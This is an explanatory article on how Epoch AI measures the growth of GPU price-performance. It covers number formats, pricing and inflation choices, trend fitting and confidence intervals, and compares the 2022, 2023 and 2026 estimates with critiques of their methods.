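# Epoch AI's measurements of GPU price-performance

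## What FLOP/s per dollar measures

The price-performance of a computer chip is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, the usual unit is FLOP/s per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second divided by its price. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI developers now train most large models on them or on similar chips. Since 2022, the research institute Epoch AI has estimated how fast this ratio grows. Its first study, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Its 2026 estimate, for AI chips bought since 2023, is a doubling every 1.7 years.

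Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the institute, a nonprofit, back to a group of volunteers who began in 2021 to collect data on hundreds of machine-learning models. Hardware prices belong in that work because computation is something AI developers have to pay for. To project the computation behind the largest future training runs, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) in effect multiplies four things:

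computation = spending on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run in seconds

If price-performance doubles and nothing else changes, the same budget trains a model with twice the computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might match human abilities multiplied spending by the computation a dollar buys. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at that forecast, finds that Cotra came close on both inputs but was badly wrong about a third, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

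Training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Bigger budgets and longer training runs account for most of the difference, so price-performance is not the largest factor. But a forecaster who knew only the prices of chips would wrongly conclude that computation was getting more expensive. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), yet the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

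### Operations, number formats and peak speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. A computer stores a floating-point number by using some bits for the digits and others for the position of the point. The FP32 format uses 32 bits for each number, enough for about seven decimal digits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Neural networks work surprisingly well with the coarser rounding, though developers often keep higher precision for the parts of training where rounding would hurt accuracy.

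Since 2017, machine-learning GPUs have also contained tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, and a dedicated circuit does it much faster than a general-purpose one.

A single chip therefore has several speeds. In Epoch AI's hardware dataset, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 19 trillion FP32 operations a second on its ordinary circuits and about 310 trillion FP16 operations a second on its tensor cores. At its listed price of $15,000, that makes either 1.3 billion or 21 billion FLOP/s per dollar, a sixteenfold difference. Both figures are correct, so measuring a trend requires one rule for choosing between them. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used FP32 for their main result. The 2026 estimate uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by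 the bits in each operation and takes the format with the highest result. For the A100, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second, whether calculated from 620 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 310 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

All these speeds are peaks taken from manufacturers' specification sheets. A chip would reach its peak only if every arithmetic circuit had work at every moment. In practice, circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory or results arrive from other chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites 20 to 70% of peak for machine-learning training, depending on the size of the model and how developers spread it over many chips, and only 5 to 20% for common supercomputer workloads. Peak and achieved speed are easy to confuse. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which republishes Epoch's data,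 first attributed its speeds to "AI-specific benchmark tests", but by March 2026 Our World in Data had changed the description to theoretical peak performance.

### Speed per dollar and computation per dollar

FLOP/s per dollar is easy to confuse with FLOP per dollar, which measures an amount of computation rather than a speed. A hypothetical chip that runs at 60 trillion FLOP/s and costs $1,000 has a price-performance of 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Calculating its FLOP per dollar also requires an assumption about how long it will run. If it runs at full speed for two years, or about 63 million seconds, each dollar buys about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, each dollar buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

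The 2023 report gives price-performance in this second unit, FLOP per dollar, and follows Cotra in assuming that a chip lasts two years. Its best chip in FP32, a consumer graphics card from AMD, reaches about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so the invented chip is close to a real one. The two-year life is a convention, and arguably short for the largest projects. In Epoch's analysis of Nvidia designs since the V100, a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

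For the growth rate, the choice of lifetime does not matter as long as it is the same for every chip. Doubling the assumed life to four years doubles the FLOP per dollar of the old chip and the new one alike, and the ratio between them stays put. In logarithms,

log(FLOP per dollar) = log(FLOP/s per dollar) + log(lifetime in seconds)

and a constant last term moves the whole trend line up without tilting it. A lifetime that changes over the years does tilt it. Suppose FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.46 years while the useful life of chips stretches steadily from two years to four over a decade. FLOP per dollar would then double in just under two years.

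The same reasoning applies to the gap between peak and achieved speed. If programs always reached 40% of peak, the trend in peak speed would match the trend in useful speed. It is less clear whether the share has held steady. According to the 2023 report, the rate at which machine-learning chips can move data to and from memory doubled only about every four years, while their peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, so memory is increasingly the bottleneck. Recent chips may have reversed this trend for some work. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips for running finished models and accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. One result, given on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A trend in FLOP/s per dollar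 would not reflect most of that difference.

### Which price, in which dollars

FLOP/s per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch's hardware dataset records release prices from catalogues and news reports, excluding bulk discounts. Cloud companies that buy tens of thousands of chips negotiate privately and may pay a different price. Prices also change after launch. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch put the typical price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, compared with the $34,000 release price in its overview. Using $26,000 instead of $34,000 raises the same chip's FLOP/s per dollar by 31%, about as much as a year of progress at the 2.46-year doubling time.

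Rental prices can move in the opposite direction. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when the chip was more than three years old, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for AI services. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 on its tensor cores, so its price-performance, measured by rental price, fell from 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in October to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in March.

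Rental prices have the advantage of including electricity, cooling, staff and the owner's other costs, plus a markup. For this reason *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting the supply of computation, suggests them as a proxy for the full cost. The 2023 report used rental prices for chips without a clear release price, such as Google's TPUs, which customers could only rent. It assumed that 40% of Google's cloud prices was profit.

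Price-performance can also be calculated from the price of a whole server, rather than the price of the chip alone or an hour's rental. In one comparison, Epoch AI divided the cost of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, by eight, so that the price of each chip included its share of the hardware connecting it to the others. The 2025 projection of model counts used $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including server and networking. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of training computation that draws on Epoch's trend, puts the figure near $45,000 for a complete training system. By these figures, the price of the card can be little more than half of what a developer spends to use it.

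Even the server price leaves out many costs. Epoch AI's notes on the cost of chip components list what else a working data centre needs, including cooling, power delivery, storage, land and the building itself. Electricity is also left out, and how much it matters depends on the chip. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a $30,000 data-centre chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about $1,750 of electricity in two years of continuous work, or 6% of its price. If the hypothetical $1,000 chip drew 350 watts, it would use about $610, or 61% of its price, so comparing chips on purchase price alone makes cheap consumer cards look like better value than they are.

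Measured progress also depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. Nominal prices are what buyers paid at the time, while constant-dollar prices restate those amounts in the money of a single year. This adjustment raises the prices of older chips, so progress looks faster. The 2026 estimate is 49% growth a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. The choice of price index is also a judgement. Our World in Data uses the US consumer price index, on the grounds that it shows what else the money could have bought. Epoch used a producer price index for the data industry in its comparison of whole servers.

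### From chips to a growth rate

With a speed and a price for each chip, the estimate itself is simple. Plot every chip as a point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its FLOP/s per dollar on the vertical, and draw the straight line that fits the points best:

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × (release date in years)

The usual method, least squares, picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Taking logarithms turns steady percentage growth, which is a curve on an ordinary scale, into a straight line. It also keeps the newest chips from dominating the fit, because a chip at twice the trend counts as much as one at half the trend, whatever the year.

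The slope *b* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year. People quote the same rate in other forms, and converting between them takes one formula:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and annual growth is written as a fraction (0.49 for 49%). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years corresponds to annual growth of about 33%. Since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301, this rate equals 0.301 / 2.46 = 0.122 orders of magnitude per year, and a tenfold gain takes 1 / 0.122, or about 8.2 years.

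| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOM per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 59% | 0.201 | 5.0 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.151 | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 0.120 | 8.3 years |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.100 | 10.0 years |
| 4 years | 19% | 0.075 | 13.3 years |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in price-performance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimate that FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Over fifteen years, it would improve 46-fold at the slow end of that range and 104-fold at the fast end.

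The interval reflects the scatter of the chips around the line. Some GPUs are bargains for their year and some are overpriced, so a slightly different set would have given a slightly different slope. Epoch's later work estimates the interval by bootstrapping. A program draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and fits the line again, many times over (a thousand in the 2023 report). The spread of the slopes gives the interval. The result describes the average trend, so an individual chip can sit well off the line without casting doubt on it.

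The interval does not account for any of the decisions made before the fit: which chips to include, which number format to take from the specification sheet, and which price to divide by. It also does not capture errors common to all the chips of a period, because these do not show up as scatter. Suppose the typical discount from list price had grown steadily from nothing to 20% over the fifteen years of data. The doubling time at the prices buyers paid would then be about 2.34 years instead of 2.46, but the points on the chart and the interval would be the same. Adding more chips at list price would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to 2.34.

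## The 2.5-year doubling time and the GPUs behind it

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made most of those decisions while compiling their list of GPUs, before they fitted any line. For Epoch AI's 2022 study, they merged two existing datasets. One, from the research organisation Median Group, covered 223 GPUs made by Nvidia and AMD. The other covered 413 GPUs made by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and drew on a survey of chip specifications by computer engineers at Northeastern University. They removed duplicates, along with variants of one product with the same specifications, such as Nvidia's Tesla K40c and K40d. They also dropped everything released before 2006. This left 470 of the 636 entries, each with a price and a speed in FP32.

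Where a trend starts can affect its slope, so the 2006 cut-off matters more than the duplicates. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list fifteen older GPUs in their appendix but found an official FLOP/s figure for only one, the graphics chip in Microsoft's Xbox 360, so they could not check the speeds of the rest. The older chips also worked differently. In 2006 Nvidia replaced its separate circuits for different steps of drawing an image with uniform cores that could do a wider range of calculations, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming those cores to do other work, followed in 2007. These are good reasons to leave out the older GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also write in the appendix that the old data looked "fishy" on the chart, which is a weaker reason because any trend looks cleaner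 without the points that do not fit it.

The speeds after 2006 also have problems. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, collected specifications for 1,929 GPUs from hardware databases and manufacturers' websites. They used each chip's base clock, the rate it can sustain. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's own documents use the boost clock, which a chip can hold only for a limited time. Sun and colleagues also recorded only one chip for cards with two, and dividing one chip's speed by the whole card's price would halve the card's price-performance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu do not mention correcting for either convention. Like a change in chip lifetimes, either would alter the trend's slope if its effect grew over the years.

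The prices are even harder to check. Sun and colleagues do not discuss prices in their paper, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published their code but not their data and do not say whether they adjusted for inflation. Raw speed doubled every 2.31 years in the dataset and speed per dollar every 2.46, so the average price must have risen by just under 2% a year, about as fast as US consumer prices. This weakly suggests that the prices were unadjusted and the real cost of GPUs stayed flat, but the prices may instead have been adjusted and GPUs may have become more expensive in real terms. If the prices were unadjusted, converting them to constant dollars would shorten the doubling time to about 2.3 years, still inside the published interval.

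### One line through 470 GPUs

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted separate lines to the whole dataset, to GPUs used in machine learning, and to the best GPU of each month. "Best" means the highest FLOP/s per dollar in one column below and the highest FLOP/s in the other. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | Doubling time of FLOP/s |
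|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 years (2.14–2.51) |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 years (1.69–2.43) |
| Best of each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 years (2.40–3.30) |

These figures are all for FP32, the format for which the authors had the most data. One of the two authors has since said that FP32 is the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats.

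The interval for the full dataset is narrow because there are so many GPUs, though its width implies that a typical GPU was off the trend by a factor of three or four, assuming release dates were evenly spread. When the study appeared, a reader objected that such scattered data could not support three significant figures. Averaging over hundreds of chips makes the slope far more certain than any single point, but the reader was right about the last digit, because the data are too scattered to distinguish 2.46 years from 2.4 or 2.6.

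The same reader thought the points before 2008 looked different from the rest, and guessed that the doubling time since then was over four years. At that rate, price-performance would have risen at most tenfold from 2008 to 2021, and matching the overall trend would have required a rise of about sevenfold in the two years before 2008. A single straight line can't show whether the growth rate changed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published no separate fit for the later years, and without their data nobody else can run one on the same chips.

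Epoch AI tested whether requiring a price had skewed the sample. The trend in raw speed for 1,848 GPUs with a published speed closely matched the trend for the 470 that also had a published price. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a forecast from December 2022, raw speed doubled every 2.34 years across 1,948 GPUs and every 2.31 years across those with a known price. GPUs with a known price were faster on average, perhaps because powerful cards are used more, so more people record what they cost. These comparisons cover only speed, so they would not show whether GPUs without a known price had been getting steadily cheaper relative to the others.

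### Why machine-learning GPUs seemed to improve faster

AI developers train most of their models on a small number of GPU designs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found 42 GPUs in 75 papers on milestone models, and 26 of those were in their dataset. Price-performance for the 26 doubled every 2.07 years, but the researchers still recommended about 2.5 years as the better estimate of hardware progress. They suspected that laboratories had become choosier. The older machine-learning GPUs were average value for their time and the newest were among the best, so some of the faster doubling came from buyers choosing better-value GPUs.

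The numbers fit that explanation. Over fifteen years, the gap between the two slopes amounts to a factor of 2.2. GPUs scatter so widely around the trend that a laboratory could gain that much by moving from an average GPU to one better than about three-quarters of its contemporaries. These gains run out once buyers have reached the best value on sale, so projecting them forward would be a mistake. But the faster rate may be more useful for estimating what past training runs cost, because it describes the chips that developers chose.

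Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also relied on the difference not being statistically significant. This is limited support because, with only 26 GPUs, the doubling time would have had to fall below about 1.8 years for the difference to count as significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) warns against taking a lack of significance as a sign that an effect is small, especially in a small study. The interval for machine-learning GPUs is compatible with progress much faster than the general trend, or somewhat slower. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's conclusion that doubling times below two years or above three are implausible is based mostly on the full dataset.

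### Whether the best GPUs improve more slowly

For the 57 monthly best GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called significantly slower than the general trend. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap between 2.54 and 2.72 years, however, which might seem to contradict their claim.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two estimates with 95% intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. The P value for the difference is 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up only 3% of the time if the true values were equal. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are further apart than their combined margins of error. But the two estimates are unlikely to both be off by their full margins in opposite directions, so the margin of error on the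 difference is smaller than that sum.

The 57 GPUs are also among the 470. Chance variation in the top GPUs moves both trends in the same direction, which makes the difference between them more certain than it would be for two separate samples. Statisticians meet the same problem when they compare one state's school test scores with the nation's. NCES's *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups*, a note from the US National Center for Education Statistics, has a formula for it:

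standard error of the difference = √(S²(whole) + (1 − 2p) × S²(part))

Here S is the standard error of each estimate and p is the fraction of all the GPUs that are in the best group. In orders of magnitude per year, the slopes are 0.1224 for all GPUs and 0.1020 for the best ones. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0060 and 0.0084. If the samples were separate, the difference would be 1.96 times its standard error, almost exactly the usual threshold for significance. With p = 57/470, it is 2.14 times its standard error, which gives a P value of about 0.03. The difference is therefore significant, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu said, but only narrowly.

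The P value is only a rough guide because the formula assumes random samples, and they picked these GPUs for being the best. Picking the best also creates a trend of its own if the number of GPUs to choose from changes, since the best of eight usually beats the average by more than the best of four does. If a typical month went from eight releases to four over the fifteen years, that alone would explain more than half of the gap. Epoch AI's December 2022 forecast gives another explanation for the similar gap in raw speed, which is that the fastest GPUs had become harder to improve while ordinary ones could still catch up.

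### The 2023 comparison

In November 2023, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with its own list of 47 machine-learning chips released since 2010, including Google's TPUs. The price-performance estimate uses 33 of these chips. Their FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for general GPUs. The 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 1.6 to 2.91 years, which is narrower than the earlier study's interval for 26 GPUs. A 95% interval would be roughly 1.5 to 3.2 years, almost exactly the earlier range.

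This time Epoch adjusted the machine-learning prices for inflation. If the 2.5-year figure for general GPUs came from unadjusted prices, the mismatch could explain more than a third of the difference between the two rates.

Epoch priced some chips by their rent, using Google Cloud's prices on 3 July 2023. With the assumed 40% profit and two-year life, a chip that rented for $1 an hour would cost $0.60 an hour, equivalent to a purchase price of about $10,500. Using one day's prices for chips of different ages could make the trend too flat, because an old chip whose rent had dropped since its launch would look like better value than it was when new. If the assumed profit were 60% instead of 40%, every rented chip would deliver 50% more computation per dollar.

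The new data on raw speed supported the earlier suspicion that machine-learning GPUs were not improving faster than GPUs in general. In 2022, their speed had appeared to double every 2.00 years, compared with 2.31 years for GPUs in general. In the 2023 fit, which included 45 machine-learning chips, speed doubled every 2.3 years in both groups.

Machine-learning chips nevertheless gave less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs. At its $34,000 release price, Nvidia's H100 offers about 2 billion FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, while AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, offers about 67 billion. H100 buyers are also paying for its tensor cores, which FP32 figures leave out, and for links to other chips that carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection in an ordinary computer. Memory also adds to the price without adding FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 3080 and the more expensive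 RTX 3090 have nearly the same peak speed, but the 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory, too little for many models, and the 3090 has 24.

The expensive chips can still improve just as quickly. Paying for features that FP32 speed does not reflect lowers the whole trend line, but changes its slope only if those features' share of the price grows or shrinks.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the 2023 report gives too much weight to obscure hardware because it counts every chip equally, however few people use it. They studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs instead. By their estimates, FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years while release prices rose 14.8% a year. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives a price-performance doubling time of about 2.5 years, the same as Epoch's figure for general GPUs. The match is partly luck, because they lacked usable prices for about a third of their GPUs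 and, from 2020, they count tensor cores towards FP32 speed, which Epoch does not.

### A forecast of speed, but not of price

In the December 2022 forecast, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to work out how fast a single GPU could eventually become. They began with 21 features of GPUs and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, which is the nominal size of the transistors in nanometres. Together these explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed among 1,948 GPUs. In their model, a GPU with ten times as many cores is about eight times as fast, and one with half the process size is about 1.3 times as fast.

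Epoch AI then extended both trends until they hit a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, which is not far above the width of a silicon atom. After that, manufacturers can still fit more cores on a chip by building each from fewer transistors, until the cores become too simple to perform well. The leanest GPU in the dataset had about 600,000 transistors per core. Because the exact limits are unknown, Epoch AI ran the projection a thousand times with different guesses. In the median run, transistors stopped shrinking around 2030 and speed stopped rising around 2033. Overall, Epoch AI projects a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores. Nvidia's L40, the fastest FP32 chip in Epoch AI's 2023 report, already reaches about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just below the bottom of that range.

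The forecast depends heavily on which GPUs supply the trend. The numbers above are for top GPUs. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu applied the method to the median GPU, the plateau came between 2032 and 2044, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would make the median GPU faster than the best. They noticed this and trusted the forecast for top GPUs more. Process size is also a doubtful input, because manufacturers now use it more as a product name than as a measurement. Transistors per square millimetre would probably have been a better input. The model also leaves out chips stacked in layers, which could raise the performance limit.

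Epoch AI had originally wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar, but found prices too hard to predict. Its forecast still includes a rough conversion for the fastest possible GPUs, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This range appears to be a mistake. A GPU that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations, so the published range is the total output of the GPU before dividing by its price. For a $1,000 GPU, the correct range would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.

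## How number formats, prices and purchases change the rate

In Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tested FP16, a shorter number format, before settling on FP32. They fitted a line to the 91 GPUs with both a price and an FP16 speed, and found that FP16 price-performance doubled every 2.30 years (95% interval 1.69 to 3.62 years). The FP32 doubling time of 2.46 years falls well inside that interval, so they treated the two formats as improving at about the same rate. But the interval corresponds to growth of 21% to 51% a year, so the two rates could still differ considerably.

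Epoch AI also excluded the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs that ran about 60 times slower in FP16 than in FP32, because it suspected errors. At least some of those speeds were probably right, because Nvidia built its GTX 10-series consumer cards of 2016 to run FP16 at one sixty-fourth of FP32 speed. Excluding them still makes sense for AI, since nobody would choose FP16 on such a card.

### Why a change of format looks like faster progress

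For its 2023 report, Epoch AI compared the tensor-core speed of machine-learning chips with their FP32 speed. The average gain was about fivefold in TF32 (a 19-bit Nvidia format that stands in for FP32), eightfold in FP16 and thirteenfold in INT8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits. On the H100, the gains were about 7, 15 and 30 times. The averages exclude chips that ran no faster in the shorter format, so they apply to chips with circuits built for it. FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

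The best-value chip also depends on the format. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 price-performance in the 2023 report, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. Based on launch prices of $999 for the Radeon and $1,599 for the RTX 4090, and the speeds in Epoch AI's hardware data, the Radeon offers nearly a fifth more FP32 speed per dollar, while the RTX 4090 offers about 70% more in FP16, a 16-bit format.

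A fitted line spreads a jump like this over the whole period. Suppose every new chip gains the same one-time speedup from some date on, and releases are spread evenly over *T* years. Least squares then adds this much to the slope, in orders of magnitude per year:

added slope = 6 × f × (1 − f) × log₁₀(speedup) / T

Here *f* is the fraction of the period that had passed when the jump came. If chips double in price-performance every 2.5 years and gain an extra factor of eight halfway through a 15-year dataset, the jump adds 0.090 to a slope of 0.120. The fitted doubling time is then 1.4 years, even though price-performance doubled every 2.5 years both before and after the jump. With 30 years of data and the jump still in the middle, the fitted doubling time would be 1.8 years.

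A forecaster who extends the 1.4-year line assumes more jumps of the same size. Some may come, but number formats have already been halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it separated the growth in raw operations per second, about 20% a year, from the additional gains from tensor cores and shorter formats.

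### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to that separation. They argue that ordinary cores and tensor cores compete for space on the same chip, so a manufacturer can cut one to make room for the other. Nvidia did this with the B300 in 2025, which has very little FP64 (64-bit) capability. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore use whichever type of core is faster at each precision. They also sample only 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, while Epoch's sample has 170 devices of many kinds.

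| Format | Speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed, Epoch AI | Speed per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed per dollar, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% a year | 36% a year | 41% a year | 30% a year |
| FP32 | 51% a year | 28% a year | 31% a year | 30% a year |

The treatment of tensor cores seems to matter more here than the choice of chips. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the older ones. Their FP16 series then roughly doubles in 2016, when those circuits arrived, and roughly quadruples in 2017 with tensor cores. By the formula above, those two jumps add about 0.074 orders of magnitude a year to an 18-year fit. Without them, growth is about 37% a year, compared with Epoch's 36%. In FP32, a fivefold jump in 2020, when tensor cores began to handle TF32, would account for nearly two-thirds of the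 gap. These estimates are rough because releases were not evenly spread and not every GPU gained the full amount.

Epoch AI's series for ordinary FP16 includes some of the jump in speed from tensor cores, which it was supposed to exclude. The series lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is exactly the chip's tensor-core speed and about 19 times the H100's ordinary FP16 speed.

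Del Sozzo and colleagues' criticism about obscure hardware partly applies to their own work. They narrowed the class of chip, but they still count each GPU model once, whether Nvidia sold a few thousand or a few million.

The growth rates for FP32 speed per dollar nearly agree, even though the growth rates for speed alone do not, because Nvidia's release prices rose 14.8% a year, which cancels out most of the extra speed. Epoch's two figures imply that prices were flat or fell slightly. The price of Nvidia's fastest GPU each year rose more steeply, by 22.7% a year.

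The price of a data-centre GPU includes its tensor cores even when the speed figure leaves them out. If Del Sozzo and colleagues had excluded tensor cores from the FP32 speed but kept the same prices, growth per dollar would have been only about 18% a year, using the same fivefold jump. A fair measure has to include a feature in both the speed and the price, or in neither. Their result is also slightly further from Epoch's than it looks, because they use nominal prices. At 2.5% inflation, their 31% becomes about 35% in constant dollars.

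Tensor cores made since 2020 can also skip zeros, a feature called sparsity, which doubles their peak speed when at least two of every four values are zero. Counting sparsity raises the rates per dollar to 50% in FP16 and 40% in FP32. The doubling is another one-time jump, and many programs cannot use it.

Economists have measured the same trend as a falling price. Baily and colleagues, in research on generative AI and productivity that Del Sozzo and colleagues summarize, found that the price of one TFLOPS (a trillion FLOP/s) fell about 24% a year. That is not the same as 24% growth in speed per dollar. If the price falls to 76% of what it was, a dollar buys 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as much, so

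doubling time = ln 2 / −ln(0.76) ≈ 2.5 years

The 24% annual fall that Baily and colleagues report in the price of a TFLOPS would match Epoch's general trend, which makes sense because they used a wide range of AMD and Nvidia GPUs and left out tensor cores. But they also report that speed grew 23% a year while prices fell 1%, which implies that the price of a TFLOPS fell about 20% a year and price-performance doubled every 3.2 years. If the published rates are logarithmic, they do add up to 24%, but the doubling time is then 2.9 years.

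### From server prices to chip sales

Epoch AI's next estimate used a different price, based on each GPU's share of the launch price of a whole Nvidia server, in October 2022 dollars. Rahman (2024) reported the result in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, a rate that corresponds to a doubling every 2.6 years.

Using server prices instead of card prices can greatly change the comparison between two chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the launch price of an A100 server at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU, and that of a comparable H100 server at about $34,000 per GPU. At those prices, the H100 offers 2.3 times as much tensor-core speed per dollar as the A100. In Epoch's 2026 data, which use card prices, it offers only 1.3 times as much in early 2023. Part of the difference is due to timing, because A100 cards sold for roughly $10,000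 to $15,000 by then, far below the 2020 server price of about $25,000 per GPU.

The 2026 estimate changed more. Epoch AI stopped asking how good each new chip was and asked what buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. The result is the average price-performance of these chips, weighted by spending. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $60 billion in total, $32 billion of it on Nvidia's GB300, so that chip had 53% of the weight. Weighting by spending addresses the complaint about obscure hardware better than restricting the sample does.

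TPP counts bits as well as operations, so a move from FP16 to FP8 does not count as progress by itself. But TPP still includes the full gain from tensor cores. An H100 scores about seven times higher with its FP16 tensor cores than with its ordinary FP32 circuits. Every major chip in the series already had tensor cores or similar circuits in 2023, however, so their introduction cannot raise a trend that starts that year.

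By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and H200. After Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, price-performance roughly doubled each year. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, and a year later it and the GB300 accounted for 79%.

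The series contains only one change of generation, and its timing has a large effect on the slope. Resampling the data cannot show how often such changes happen. Dating the chips by when Nvidia first shipped them gives a slower rate, because buyers moved to better chips faster than Nvidia released them. A dollar spent on the GB300 in mid-2025 bought about 3.7 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the A100 in early 2023. But Nvidia had been shipping the A100 since June 2020, and spread over those five years, the gain is about 30% a year.

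The mix of purchases sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to technology. Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to meet US limits on exports to China, and the H20 delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025 and almost none by the autumn, after the US banned its export. Average performance per dollar rose as H20 purchases fell, but the effect on the full three-year trend is small.

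### Rerunning the 2026 estimate

Epoch published performance per dollar and spending for each quarter, which is enough to reproduce the 49% and then change one assumption at a time. The first row below is Epoch's own result, and the other rows are recalculated from its quarterly data.

| Version | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's published fit | 49% | 1.7 years |
| First and last quarters only | 40% | 2.0 years |
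| Only A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 | 48% | 1.8 years |
| GB300 scored in FP8 instead of FP4 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| H100 at $25,000 throughout | 42% | 2.0 years |
| GB300 in FP8 and H100 at $25,000 | 34% | 2.4 years |

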